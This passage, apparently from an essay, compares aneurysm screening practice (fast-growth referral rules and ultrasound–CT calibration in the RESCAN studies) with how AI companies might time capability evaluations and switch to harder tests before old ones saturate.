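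Aneurysm programmes also have a rule for unusually fast growth. The UK National Screening Committee's *NHS abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA) screening annual standards report published* (2024) includes referrals of men whose aneurysms measured at least 40 mm and had grown by 10 mm or more in a year. But the rule applies only after a scan has found the growth. AI companies can react sooner because many new tools and harnesses are public. On the day one appears, a company can raise its estimate of the chance of crossing the limit and test at once if that chance exceeds q. It could then test less often when few new tools appear, though it would still miss improvements that attackers keep private.

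### When the test changes

Ultrasound measures small and large aneurysms on the same millimetre scale, and it still works above 55 mm. AI evaluations can show little further improvement once strong models solve nearly all the tasks, so a company has to switch to a harder test partway through a model's record.

Aneurysm researchers have handled a simpler version of this problem. Four of the RESCAN studies used both ultrasound and CT, and CT gave larger diameters on average. The difference stayed constant during follow-up, so Thompson and colleagues could put both kinds of scan on one scale by adjusting the CT readings by a fixed amount within each study. That amount ranged from 1.8 to 3.9 mm. A correction from one study could therefore be wrong by about 2 mm in another, which is more than a year of growth for an average man in the 2011 simulation.

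An AI company could similarly run the old and new tests on the same stored models. A fixed adjustment would work only where both tests still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Two models may both score 98 on the old test but 20 points apart on the new one, and adding a constant to both old scores cannot recover that difference. The company therefore needs to introduce the new test before its models saturate the old one. It also has to convert the limit, because 50 on the old test may correspond to 35 on the new one.
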